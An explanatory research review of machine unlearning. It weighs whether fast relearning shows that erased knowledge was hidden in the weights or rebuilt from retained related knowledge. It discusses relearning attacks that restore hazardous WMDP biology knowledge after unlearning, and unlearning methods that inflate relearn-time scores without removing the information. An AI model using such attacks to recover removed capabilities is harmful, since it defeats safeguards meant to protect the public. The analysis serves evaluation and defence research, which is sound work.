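# Restored or rebuilt? Adjacent knowledge as an explanation of fast relearning in neural networks

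## Two explanations of why a lost capability returns quickly

Machine unlearning is further training or editing meant to remove particular knowledge, or a capability, from a trained model. Developers want it because privacy law in the European Union and elsewhere gives people a right to have their data erased, because copyright holders object to models that have memorised their work, and because a language model may hold knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted material would remove it, but this usually costs too much for a large model, so researchers look for cheaper methods. They call the material a developer wants the model to forget the *forget set*, and the material whose knowledge should stay the *retain set*.

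The methods that need less computation often look successful at first. The model fails questions about the forget set and keeps most of its other abilities. But a little further training, called *relearning*, can bring the lost performance back. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a case from work by Jakub Łucki and colleagues. A language model, Zephyr-7B, scored 64.4% on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. Łucki and colleagues then applied RMU, an unlearning method that perturbs a model's internal activations on hazardous prompts and preserves them on harmless ones. The score fell to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Five samples cannot contain the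 answers to a test of about 1,300 questions.

Results like this have two competing explanations. Under *restoration*, information or machinery from the original training was still in the weights, and the extra training made it usable again. Under *reconstruction*, the model rebuilt the capability from related knowledge that nobody had tried to remove. A more thorough unlearning method could solve the problem if restoration is right, but if reconstruction is right, the capability could still return after a developer had erased every trace of the forget set.

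### The wrapper claim

When a lost capability returns quickly, the usual explanation is that it was restored rather than rebuilt. In its current form, this explanation goes back to *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The work is dated and used very small models, but later papers still rely on its reasoning. Jain and colleagues wanted models whose capabilities they could specify in advance. They used a software library called Tracr to compile a counting program directly into a transformer's weights. They also trained a transformer of about 3 million parameters on strings from an artificial grammar, where one of its tasks was to count how often a given letter occurred. To get closer to ordinary language, they trained 91-million-parameter models on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories.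 They then fine-tuned each model in a way meant to displace the old capability (a model that could count the letter *a* now had to count *b*, for instance) and afterwards trained it again on the original task, a step they called reverse fine-tuning. They argued that if the old behaviour came back within a few steps, the fine-tuning had never meaningfully altered the capability and had only added a thin transformation on top, which they called a *wrapper*.

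The old behaviour came back quickly in the grammar setting. Models whose original training had included plenty of *b*-counting recovered the *a*-counting task in 100 to 1,000 steps, and models that had seen little *b*-counting needed about 3,000. For comparison, Jain and colleagues also taught *a*-counting to a model that had learned to count *b* but never *a*. It too reached perfect accuracy, but only after 4,500 steps and at the larger of two learning rates. The previously taught models were therefore faster, but the slowest of them still needed about two-thirds as many steps as this one.

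They also had evidence other than speed. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, they could bring back the old task by deleting 5 to 15 neurons. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, could still recover the count of *a*. Deleting neurons teaches a network almost nothing, so the pruning result is much stronger evidence that a mechanism survived than any relearning curve. However, when they fine-tuned a compiled model with a very large learning rate, reverse fine-tuning failed to revive the capability.

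Some later work still uses the relearning test but bases its whole conclusion on it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), for example, retrains the model on paragraphs about the erased concept that leave out direct answers to the test questions, and takes any recovery as a sign that the information was suppressed rather than removed. That inference holds only if the model could not have reached the answers any other way.

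### What speed leaves open

Researchers have used relearning speed to measure unlearning for years. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines relearn time as the number of epochs (passes through the data) an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on the forgotten data. It treats a short relearn time as a sign that more information remains. It also describes a refinement, the Anamnesis Index, on which a value near 1 indicates effective unlearning and a value far below 1 indicates leftover information. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) trains unlearned models on the forgotten data for 100 epochs and adds up the error at each epoch, so slower relearning gives a higher score.

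Deeb and Roger (2024) argue in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that the number of steps a model needs to recover isn't enough to tell whether the information was hidden or gone. There is no baseline for how few steps would indicate that it was only hidden.

The rival hypothesis starts from this gap and attributes fast relearning to adjacent knowledge. Networks learn a task quickly when they already have most of what it requires, which is why fine-tuning works. If a model had read widely in Spanish, Italian, French and Latin but had never seen a word of Portuguese, a short course of Portuguese text would probably teach it to read the language passably. No one would conclude that Portuguese had been in the weights all along. A second model that had also read Portuguese, and whose developers had then erased it perfectly, would relearn the language at the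 same speed, so an observer who measured only that speed would wrongly conclude that the erasure had failed.

Relearning speed is especially hard to interpret for unlearning because the methods are meant to preserve related knowledge. A developer who removes dangerous virology wants to keep ordinary biology, which is an excellent starting point for learning virology. The capability should therefore return quickly even after a perfect unlearning method, at least when the retain set is close to the forget set. Fast relearning is evidence of incomplete removal only once someone has measured how fast a model that never had the capability learns it.

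A model can quickly learn a capability it never had. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tests classifiers retrained without one class, for ten choices of the missing class. Each starts at 0% accuracy on that class. One relearning attack raises this to between 39% and 86%, about 70% on average, and another raises it to between 4% and 54%. These classifiers had no knowledge of the missing class to restore, but if a paper had reported such numbers only for an unlearned model, it could easily have presented them as proof of hidden knowledge.

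A slow return doesn't settle the question either. Deeb and Roger point out that some methods deliberately make fine-tuning slower or harder, which would improve a relearn-time score without removing the information. Relearning can also be slow unintentionally. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network first learns an artificial grammar and then trains on a version with some rules deleted. The longer this second phase lasts, the longer the network takes to relearn the deleted rules. When relearning starts from the latest point tested, the network relearns rules at three levels of the grammar more slowly than a randomly initialised network does, and is faster only at the root. The paper's explanation is that the second phase kept lowering the probability of the deleted rules, and the network has to reverse this before it makes any progress. The result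 comes from a single random seed, but it shows that relearning can be slower than learning from scratch, and that suppression can cause this.

### Where regained performance can come from

"Restored or rebuilt" is a little too neat, because a score can rise for reasons that are neither. It helps to separate four sources.

One explanation is stored *residue*, which is anything the original training on the forget set left in the weights, from whole facts to reusable features. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives a literal example. In a small network with a fixed readout, a suppressed feature keeps a useful score, but that score is below the threshold at which the output unit switches on. Restoring the unit's old bias, a single saved number, partly exposes the feature. The paper notes that this intervention requires a saved copy of the earlier network and that the study does not establish that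 large language models behave the same way.

Another explanation is *inference from retained knowledge*. A model can often work out a missing fact from related facts it still has. Deeb and Roger give the example of the World Health Organization's founding date. A model with no memory of the date could use general knowledge to rule out a million years ago, though it could hardly choose between 1948 and 1949. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that for five unlearning methods, across most of the models tested, recovery was higher on questions that require several steps of reasoning than on direct ones. It concludes that models can use intact relational knowledge to reconstruct indirectly what should have been erased. That may be right, but the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the same pattern would appear if the fact were still stored and unlearning had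 blocked only the direct route to it.

A third source is *content that the relearning data supply*. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo et al., 2024) studied "Who's Harry Potter", a version of the language model Llama-2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. After further training on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of their text, the model's familiarity with the Harry Potter world came close to the original Llama-2's. Presumably some of this knowledge had survived the fine-tuning and some came from the 8,000 sentences. The comparison was with the original model, which already had knowledge of the books, so it doesn't show how much was retained and how much was newly learned.

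The effect is more pronounced when the model is trained on the secret itself. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that an edited model recovers a planted secret after one training step on it, and remarks that a secret which returns in one step was not removed. But the unedited model, which had the secret throughout, needed two steps by the same criterion, so step counts this small do not show which model retains more of the secret. The study's better evidence that the secret remained is a probe that reads it perfectly from the edited model. When the further training used background text that never showed the secret, the edited model's probability of producing it stayed below 0.3% for fifty steps, and that of a randomly initialised control stayed below 2%.

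Researchers try to close off this route by keeping the relearning data and the tested items apart. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines the two sets as having no items in common. Separate items can still share content, however. In *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark with relearning data of graded relevance, recovery was stronger the more the data overlapped with the unlearning material, as both hypotheses predict. But all of the benign relearning data had some effect, even paragraphs of *lorem ipsum*, the mock-Latin filler text. Since filler text teaches no biology, whatever it brings back must have been available to the model in some form, either as stored facts or as general knowledge that the unlearning had blocked along with them.

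The last source is *practice with the answer format*. A model can gain on a multiple-choice test because it has become used to picking a letter. Feng and colleagues scored the same relearned models by the probability of the answer's letter and by the probability of its text. The models tended to return to the base model's accuracy when scored by letter, but they fell short when scored by text, particularly after one of the two unlearning methods. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* goes further and identifies syntax as the hidden cause of unlearning failures.

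Of these four, only inference from retained knowledge is strictly reconstruction. Learning content from the relearning data is ordinary training, and format practice may change little more than how the model expresses its existing knowledge. Experimenters have to rule out both, whether they are arguing for reconstruction or restoration.

### Three claims about survival

Suppose the residue is real. Papers then tend to run together three claims about it, which need different evidence.

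The claim that *information* survived is about the weights as a whole, and Deeb and Roger make it precise. Let Y be the answer to a question (say, 1948 or 1949), θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has fully removed the information if the mutual information between U(θ) and Y is zero, I(U(θ), Y) = 0. Someone who analysed the unlearned weights completely would then learn nothing about which date the training data had contained. Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to answers that nobody could practically guess, since otherwise general knowledge would carry information about Y too.

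A stronger claim is that the original *mechanism* survived, meaning that the circuit that used to compute the answer still computes it, but something further along blocks or distorts the result. Jain and colleagues' pruning experiment is evidence for this claim, but a relearning curve is not, because a new circuit built on the old information would produce the same curve.

The weakest claim is that the network lost every forgotten fact but kept some *features*, internal distinctions it first developed to store those facts, and that these only helped it relearn the facts faster from suitable data. Features alone cannot bring back an arbitrary date that is absent from the relearning data, so unguessable items like this are a useful test of whether more than features survived.

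*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measures how accessible forgotten knowledge still is before any relearning. This measure predicts how much a model regains overall, but not which facts return. According to the paper, relearning on a few entities reopens a pathway common to all of them, and the course of the attack largely determines which held-out facts return. The model-level result therefore does not show that a particular fact had left a readable trace.

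### The reference model and excess recovery

The obvious way to supply the missing baseline is to build the innocent model. A *reference model* is a model trained from the start without the forget set and then given the same relearning as the unlearned model: the same data, the same number of steps, the same learning rate. Many papers call it the oracle, and Feng and colleagues call it the retain model. It has adjacent knowledge and no residue, so its improvement estimates how much of the unlearned model's improvement needs no residue to explain it. What remains is the *excess recovery*:

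excess recovery = (gain of the unlearned model) − (gain of the reference model)

Suppose an unlearned model scores 30% on the forgotten material and 80% after relearning, a gain of 50 points. The reference model also starts at 30% but reaches only 55%, a gain of 25, so the excess is 25 points. Without the reference model, a reader would have credited all 50 points to hidden knowledge, even though any model with the same background would have gained half of them.

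Jain and colleagues had the data needed for this calculation in 2023. In their TinyStories experiment, they fine-tuned models to stop writing stories with a plot twist, then trained them on twist stories again. They did the same with a control model whose original training had contained no twist stories. One of the fine-tuned models began at the same level as the control, so the subtraction is simple.

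| Steps of training on twist stories | Fine-tuned model, stories with a twist | Control model, stories with a twist | Excess recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | – |
| 30 | 56% | 31% | 25 points |
| 300 | 69% | 44% | 25 points |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | −6 points |

The excess appears early and is gone by the end because the control catches up. Another fine-tuned model that also began at 12% has an excess of 13, 37 and 0 points at the same three stages. So a single figure for excess recovery means little unless we know how much relearning produced it, and a very long relearning run will hide residue that would show up in a short one. The figures are also rough. Nearly every percentage in the original results is close to a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on very few stories, and the 6-point deficit may be a single story. The control never caught up on another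 measure, the models' loss on twist stories.

The subtraction depends on two shaky assumptions. The first is that the two models have equal adjacent knowledge. Unlearning tends to damage knowledge related to its target. Lynch and colleagues found that the "Who's Harry Potter" model had also lost familiarity with English mythology and with the production of the Harry Potter films. An unlearned model with this kind of damage has less to rebuild from than the reference does, so the excess understates the residue.

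The formula also assumes that gains add up, so that 25 points from adjacent knowledge plus 25 points from residue make 50, which will not hold near the top of a scale. Different starting points can also distort the result. In another invented case, the unlearned model goes from 25% to 60% and the reference from 40% to 60%. The formula gives an excess of 15 points, although the two models end up equal. Unlearning may have stopped the model from making educated guesses that the reference could already make, and relearning may only have restored that ability. The WMDP result may partly reflect the same effect. RMU perturbs the activations on hazardous prompts generally, so the score of 29.9% may well be lower than that of a model with good general biology and no hazardous training. Final scores should therefore be reported alongside the gains.

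Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made this type of comparison in *UNO*. They removed classes of images from generative models and compared how fast each unlearned model and a retrained oracle learned the removed class. On MNIST (handwritten digits), the unlearned model was slower than the oracle, which they took as a sign that the unlearning had worked. On CelebA (celebrity faces), the unlearned model was faster, and they concluded that it still encoded the forgotten data. The second inference is safer, because slower learning is compatible with successful removal but strong suppression can also cause a delay, as the grammar experiment in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* shows.

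Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, build this asymmetry into their method, though they apply it to internal representations rather than to relearning gains. They train ten reference models with different random seeds and compare the unlearned model against the spread among them. They count a model outside that spread as detectably different from retraining, but they don't treat falling inside it as proof of forgetting, because that shows only that no difference was detected. Measuring excess recovery requires the same caution and several reference models, because one lucky or unlucky training run could produce a gap of a few points.

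Even a large and reliable excess shows only residue, meaning that the original training on the forget set left behind something that helped relearning. Whole facts, an intact circuit or a handful of useful features would all raise the number, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. To identify what remains, an experimenter has to examine the network's internals or choose test items that features alone could not recover.

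For language models the main obstacle is cost, since a true reference model requires a second pretraining run. A few groups have trained such models for biology by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. Deeb and Roger avoid the second run by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that nobody could guess from the first set.

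## Facts that can be worked out from other facts

Reconstruction is a plausible explanation of fast relearning only if a model can combine facts it still has into one it lacks. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots*, using facts that no training document stated. They were concerned that a developer could censor every explicit statement of a dangerous fact in the training data and still leave hints to it in other documents.

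### An unnamed city

The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-3.5, OpenAI's language model, on questions about five cities with meaningless labels such as "City 50337". Each training example gave the distance or compass direction between one of these cities and another city, which usually had its real name. City 50337 was Paris, and the others were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but the examples never identified them. One distance places a city somewhere on a large circle, and several distances narrow its location to a small area. To make the task harder, the experimenters used only named cities at least 2,000 km away, added an error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest 100 km. Each hidden city had about 5,000 training examples.

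They then asked the models about the hidden cities directly, with none of the training examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. The ten fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average. On multiple-choice questions about local food, where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, the models gave the right answer an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about food, so the models had to combine the city's location with what they already knew about the country's cooking.

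Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when given up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt. Treutlein and colleagues take this as a sign that the models work out the city during training rather than when they answer. A fact inferred this way ends up in the weights, where it looks like any other learned fact. Finding a forgotten fact in the weights after relearning therefore doesn't show that it was there before.

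A single document may contain almost no evidence. In another task, each training example reported one flip of a biased coin. Telling a bias of 70% from one of 80% with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The fine-tuned models' probabilities were enough to tell which bias a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4.

The ability was unreliable, though. The experimenters chose famous cities because GPT-3.5 was strongly biased towards them. When the hidden city was Ankara, it would answer Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It also had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

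GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, and its average distance error on the city task was about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. Both models are now several generations old, so current systems would probably score at least 56%, but results from two old models aren't enough to estimate a rate of improvement. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability, in which models use facts stated in earlier training to make inferences about procedural data (examples of something being done, as opposed to statements about it). In a relearning experiment, too, the retained knowledge is in place before the new data arrives.

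The city experiment shows that training can supply a fact that nobody stated, which is a more basic result than relearning. No model in the experiment lost a fact and got it back.

### A deleted family relation

In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) ask which other facts would have to be deleted along with a fact that a developer wants to remove. They invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts between them, and fine-tuned language models on these facts. They also wrote 48 rules for deducing one family relationship from others.

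Suppose the developer deletes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, and the model keeps these two:

- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.
- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.

One of the rules reads

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

In words, if X's husband is Z and Y's father is also Z, then Y is X's child. Camila's husband is Xavier, and Xavier is also Wyatt's father, so the rule yields the deleted fact, (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). In a real family this could be wrong, since Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. But a very likely guess may be enough for someone trying to recover a secret.

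Deleting either premise blocks this deduction. If the model no longer knows who Wyatt's father is, the marriage alone implies nothing about children. But there may be other ways to deduce the same fact. If the model still knows that Wyatt's mother is Camila, a rule with a single premise is enough. If it knows that Wyatt has a brother and that the brother's mother is Camila, another rule gives the fact in one step. A deleted premise may also follow from facts that remain, so the developer has to trace each premise back in turn. In this dataset, blocking every way to deduce one fact can take more than ten deletions.

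Wu and colleagues call the result *deep unlearning*. Let K be the facts the model had, U the facts unlearning removed, and R the rules. The deductive closure Ω(K∖U, R) contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them by repeated use of the rules. A method has deeply unlearned the target k if k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R). Wu and colleagues look for *minimal* sets of deletions, in which every deletion is needed to keep the target from being deduced. A target often has several such sets. They score a method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using the set for which this share is highest. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept.

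Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, deleting one of 55 target facts at a time. No method reached 80% on both measures. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the target text less likely, had the best result on accuracy. When it removed at least 80% of a minimal set from Llama2-7b, the model also lost 23% of its other facts from the dataset. The three better methods scored about ten points higher on the two larger models than on the two smaller ones, which the researchers think may be because larger models better capture the connections between the facts.

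These scores measure what somebody could deduce after extracting the retained facts. They don't show that the model makes the deduction itself, and one result suggests that it often doesn't. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little loss of accuracy, so many of the models must have kept enough premises to imply the target, yet failed to give it when asked. They may never have combined the premises, or unlearning may have suppressed the answer however they reached it. Further training could plausibly change either.

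Deep unlearning is also a stricter standard than retraining. A reference model trained on everything except the one sentence about Camila's child would still learn about the marriage and who Wyatt's father is, so it would fail the deep-unlearning test. An unlearned model could match this reference, with an excess recovery of zero, and still let a user work out the deleted fact. Whether that is acceptable depends on the reason for the deletion. It may satisfy a person who asked for one document to be removed, but not a developer who wants the capability to be absent.

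Later work has kept to this stricter standard. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) argues that indirect questions can be used to reconstruct a deleted fact, and proposes testing for this with a strong language model as an adversary. It also accounts for the possibility that a model may only partly know the supporting facts, especially for rare names, a problem Wu and colleagues avoided by fine-tuning on invented people. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) works backwards from the target fact to decide which supporting premises to remove.

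### A reference model that also recovers

In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) measured reconstruction and restoration in the same experiment. They used models that represent a *knowledge graph* rather than language models. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts in the form (head, relation, tail), such as (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross). Each fact is a *triple*, and the people, places and things in it are *entities*.

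An *embedding* of the graph gives every entity and every relation its own vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. In TransE, the simplest of the three kinds of embedding that Fazel and colleagues used, the score of a triple is

d = ‖h + r − t‖₁

where h, r and t are the vectors of the head, relation and tail after scaling to length one. The model adds the relation to the head and measures how far the result lies from the tail, so a small distance marks a plausible fact. To complete a triple with a missing entity, it ranks every entity in the graph by this distance. The usual measure of success is mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. A correct answer in first place counts 1, in second place ½, in tenth place ⅒, and the MRR is the average over many questions.

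Their main dataset, FB15k-237, has 14,541 entities and about 272,000 training facts about the real world. They marked a random 10% of these facts for deletion and also trained a reference model. After unlearning, they gave every model ordinary further training on true facts, which they call the update. It mixed facts the models had kept with facts no model had seen, and included none of the deleted ones. The owner of a growing knowledge graph would routinely train a model this way, so the update doesn't require an attacker.

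The reference model could predict many of the deleted facts before the update began. Its MRR on them was 0.221, compared with 0.273 for the original model, which had trained on them. A random ranking of 14,541 entities would score below 0.001. In a real graph, a model can predict some facts from others, and for the reference model the deleted facts were like any other unseen facts. The original model had a similar score, 0.214, on a separate test set of facts it had never seen. Some of this success may come from ranking common answers highly for a given relation. That is weaker inference than the family deduction, but it also requires no trace of the deleted fact.

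The reference model improved further during the update. The table gives scores on a sample of 500 deleted facts for one run with TransE. GraphDPO and ZeroFisher are existing unlearning methods for knowledge graphs, and Fazel and colleagues propose KAU (Kernel-Anticipated Unlearning).

| Model | MRR on deleted facts before the update | After the update | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.224 | 0.262 | 0.038 |
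| GraphDPO | 0.229 | 0.317 | 0.088 |
| ZeroFisher | 0.253 | 0.316 | 0.063 |
| KAU | 0.227 | 0.285 | 0.058 |

Before the update, GraphDPO scored almost the same as the reference model, so an audit at that point would have passed it. After the update, their scores were far apart. A difference in starting scores cannot explain that gap.

Fazel and colleagues count only the excess recovery, measured in MRR, as a failure to forget, and call it *leakage*. They report each method under the version of the update that made it leak most, at the point in training where leakage peaked, so the reference model's rise differs from row to row in the next table, which gives averages over seven runs.

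| Method | Rise in MRR | Reference model's rise in the same update | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphDPO | 0.0789 | 0.0351 | 0.0437 |
| ZeroFisher | 0.0933 | 0.0192 | 0.0741 |
| KAU | 0.0634 | 0.0419 | 0.0215 |

A model with no residue would have shown 44% of GraphDPO's recovery and two-thirds of KAU's. On this sample, the reference model trailed the original model by about 0.057 before the update, and it had closed roughly 60% of that gap by the point at which GraphDPO leaked most.

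Part of the reference model's rise may come from the new facts in the update, which are extra evidence. When Fazel and colleagues ran an update with only 6,000 new facts, the model's MRR rose by 0.011 to 0.015, depending on when they measured it. The standard update, with about 40,000 mostly familiar facts, raised it by 0.022 to 0.041. Going over familiar facts again therefore seems to help the model infer missing ones, though the two updates differ too much in size to determine exactly how much each kind of fact contributes.

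The leakage is also larger than the random variation between reference models. Fazel and colleagues trained two more reference models with different random seeds, and KAU's leakage with TransE was five times the largest spread among the three. ZeroFisher's figures are less reliable, because some of its runs forgot almost nothing and others forgot too much at the same settings.

### How repairing true facts brings back a deleted one

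To delete a fact, these methods move the vectors of the entities in it. But each entity has only one vector, and all the facts about that entity depend on it.

In a toy example, each vector is a single number. A woman is at 0. The relation "employer" adds 3 and her employer is at 3, so that fact fits exactly. The relation "birthplace" adds 5 and her birthplace is at 5, so that fact fits exactly too. To delete the employer fact, an unlearning method moves the woman to −2. Both facts now miss by 2, although only the employer fact was meant to be deleted. The owner later trains the model on true facts that include her birthplace but never mention her employer. Training reduces the birthplace error by moving her back towards 0, and once she is there, the employer fact fits exactly again.

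This is restoration, because the positions of the employer and the relation had survived from the original training and together still encoded the fact. The fact became usable again once the woman's vector returned to its old place. The reference model uses the same kind of vectors, but no edit has moved them, so its update has nothing to undo.

Fazel and colleagues traced the recovery to these vectors by building hybrid models. Each hybrid took one group of vectors from the model after the update and everything else from the model before it, and they measured its MRR on the deleted facts. The vectors of entities that occur in deleted facts reproduced 95% to 105% of the full rise on their own. Relation vectors reproduced at most 5.4% for the three unlearned models, and the vectors of the remaining entities changed the MRR by at most 0.0014.

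However, the reference model's recovery ran through the same group of vectors, which reproduced 105% of its rise. Inferred and restored facts both come back through the entities involved, so finding where in the network a recovery happens does not show whether the fact was inferred or restored.

The better evidence for repair comes from varying how much damage unlearning does. KAU includes a term that keeps the scores of true facts close to their original values during unlearning, and removing it raised leakage by almost half, from 0.0111 to 0.0161. If the repair explanation is right, the update also need not repeat the facts that the edit damaged, because any true fact about the same entities should pull their vectors back. With only new facts in the update, GraphDPO still showed 68% of its usual leakage and ZeroFisher 79%.

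KAU tries to predict the repair in advance and to delete each fact in a way that will survive it. At each step it draws a sample of true facts about the affected entities, along with invented but plausible ones that stand in for facts the owner may add later. It then estimates how training on the sample would move the vectors. In simplified form the estimate is

Δ = −Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + σI)⁻¹r

Here r lists how much worse the edit has made each sampled fact, and Φ records how each fact's score responds to small changes in the vectors. The matrix ΦΦᵀ, called the tangent kernel, therefore measures how much training on one fact shifts the score of another. Its entry for two facts with no entity in common is zero. The constant σ accounts for a real update being too short to repair everything. KAU scores the deleted fact at both the current and predicted positions, and keeps editing until the fact is implausible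 at both, or at least as implausible as a preset target.

The formula shows which edits last. Any edit is a mixture of movements in different directions, and each direction has a number λ that measures how strongly the sampled facts depend on it. After the predicted repair, a fraction σ/(λ + σ) of the movement in that direction remains. A tenth remains if λ is nine times σ, and all of it remains if no sampled fact depends on the direction, because λ is then zero. The toy case had only one direction, so any change that disturbed the employer disturbed the birthplace too. Vectors of 200 numbers can move in many more directions, and KAU favours those that the true facts don't depend on.

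This calculation simplifies real training considerably, but its predictions were at least partly right. For 1,000 deleted facts, the predicted and actual changes in score had a correlation of 0.53, but a rank correlation of only 0.21. The 20% of facts with the lowest predicted recovery barely recovered, and the 20% with the highest recovered the most. Removing the prediction from KAU more than doubled its leakage, from 0.0111 to 0.0250.

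Compared with GraphDPO, the stronger of the two existing methods, KAU reduced leakage by 46% to 63% on FB15k-237, depending on the type of embedding, and by 50% to 82% on a larger graph, CoDEx-L. It also preserved more of the knowledge that was meant to be kept. Some leakage remained on both graphs, so some deleted information survives or the repair has effects that the method doesn't predict.

A method can score well on leakage by forgetting very little. A version of KAU with no forgetting term leaked only 0.0013, but it removed less than half as much as the reference model lacked. Fazel and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at similar levels of forgetting, and KAU still leaked least.

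GraphDPO's final score in the single run, 0.317, is above the original model's score on the same facts, which works out at about 0.281 before any update. Undoing the edit would only return the score to the original level, so the extra training must also have made these facts easier to predict, as it did for the reference model. Giving the original model the same update would show how much of the recovery comes from undoing the edit and how much from further learning.

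### What carries over to language models

A language model spreads its facts about an entity across weights that it uses for nearly everything, rather than keeping them in a separate vector for that entity. Nobody can write down which weights a given training sentence will move without a lot of computation. Fazel and colleagues say that their closed formula is practical because a triple's score depends on only three vectors, which is not the case in a deep network. Methods don't transfer easily in the other direction either. Fazel and colleagues added three defences designed for deep networks to GraphDPO to prevent relearning, and none reduced its leakage by more than 11%.

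The general mechanism could still apply, since it only requires that forgotten and retained knowledge share parameters and that unlearning disturb both. Wu and colleagues found this kind of damage in language models. When gradient ascent removed at least 80% of a minimal set, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. The damage was worst close to the target, as it is in a graph. If later training repaired those relationships, it might well restore the target too.

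Repair would also explain why relearning data with no relevant content can work so well on language models. Five harmless samples restored most of Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions, and even filler text had some effect in *BLUR*. In a knowledge graph, training on facts that share no entity or relation with a deleted fact should have little or no effect on that fact. In a language model, there may be no completely unrelated training text, because all text passes through the same layers. But this is an argument from analogy, and no one has shown that relearning undid the edit in Zephyr-7B in the way Fazel and colleagues describe. A model with good general knowledge of biology might recover in other ways.

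Wu and colleagues' invented families would allow a more direct test. Someone could make a model unlearn that Wyatt is Camila's child, then train it only on the jobs and birthplaces of the people involved. None of the 48 rules derives a family relationship from a biographical fact, so if the model recovered the target fact, that would suggest repair. The test would still need a reference model, because the dataset imitates real families closely enough that other details hint at who is related. Children usually have their father's surname, are often born in the same state as a parent, and have birth years that fit their mother's.

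How much a reference model recovers depends more on the facts than on the type of network. Fazel and colleagues contrast their reference model with a language model that another group had retrained without facts about fictitious authors. After harmless fine-tuning, that model regained none of those facts. An invented author's details are arbitrary, so they can't be worked out from the model's other knowledge, whereas the facts in a real knowledge graph constrain one another. A reference model for real-world knowledge is likely to behave more like the knowledge-graph model, so a benchmark of invented authors would probably underestimate how much a language model can rebuild.

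## Facts that cannot be guessed from other facts

Arbitrary details, such as an invented author's birthplace, are a good test of restoration because a model cannot reconstruct them from other facts. If experimenters make a model unlearn a set of these details, retrain it on some of them and find that the others come back too, the others must still have been in the weights.

### Words left out of the retraining

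This idea long predates large language models. In *Learning and relearning in Boltzmann machines* (1986), Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski taught a small network to connect 20 written words with their meanings, damaged its connections and retrained it on 18 of the words. The other two words also improved, because the network spreads each word over many connections, and repairing them for 18 words partly repairs them for the other two. An undated and unreviewed re-implementation, cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, describes the original recovery as nearly perfect.

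The re-implementation found a much weaker effect. It used backpropagation, now the standard way to train a network, instead of the original learning rule. cybertronai set half the weights to zero and retrained for 50 cycles. Over 30 runs, the share of correct output units for the two left-out words rose from 80.5% to 82.5% on average, but in about half the runs it fell slightly. With 200 cycles, it fell by 5 points on average.

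The words in this version also shared parts of their meanings, because each meaning combined two of only four basic patterns. When every word had an independent random meaning, the left-out words did not recover at all. Some of the small gain may therefore have come from the network relearning the shared patterns from the 18 words. Besides leaving an item out of the retraining, experimenters must make sure that the remaining items contain nothing that would help the network answer it.

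### Accessible facts and held-out facts

Deeb and Roger designed their test around facts that cannot be guessed from other facts. Under their criterion of zero mutual information, unlearning should produce the same weights, apart from the randomness of training, whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

Nobody can rerun history to check this, so they estimate it with an attack. They look for facts that nobody could realistically guess from one another or from the rest of the training data, and split them at random into an accessible set T and a held-out set V. The developer unlearns both sets. The attacker then receives the unlearned model and the facts in T, and tries to recover the facts in V. The best unlearning method, U*, leaves the strongest attacker with the lowest accuracy:

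U* = argmin_U max_Attack E[Accuracy_V(Attack_T(U_{T∪V}(θ)))]

Here θ is the original weights, and E is the average over random splits of the facts. The attack, *retraining on T* (RTT), fine-tunes the model on T. If unlearning has suppressed all the facts in the same way, training the model to state those in T should also make those in V available.

High accuracy on V is stronger evidence than low accuracy. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that a model can score 80% on questions with four equally likely options only if it has, on average, at least 0.96 of the 2 bits needed to identify each answer. A model that scores 25% may have none of this information, but it could also have any amount up to the full 2 bits, because another attack might have recovered more.

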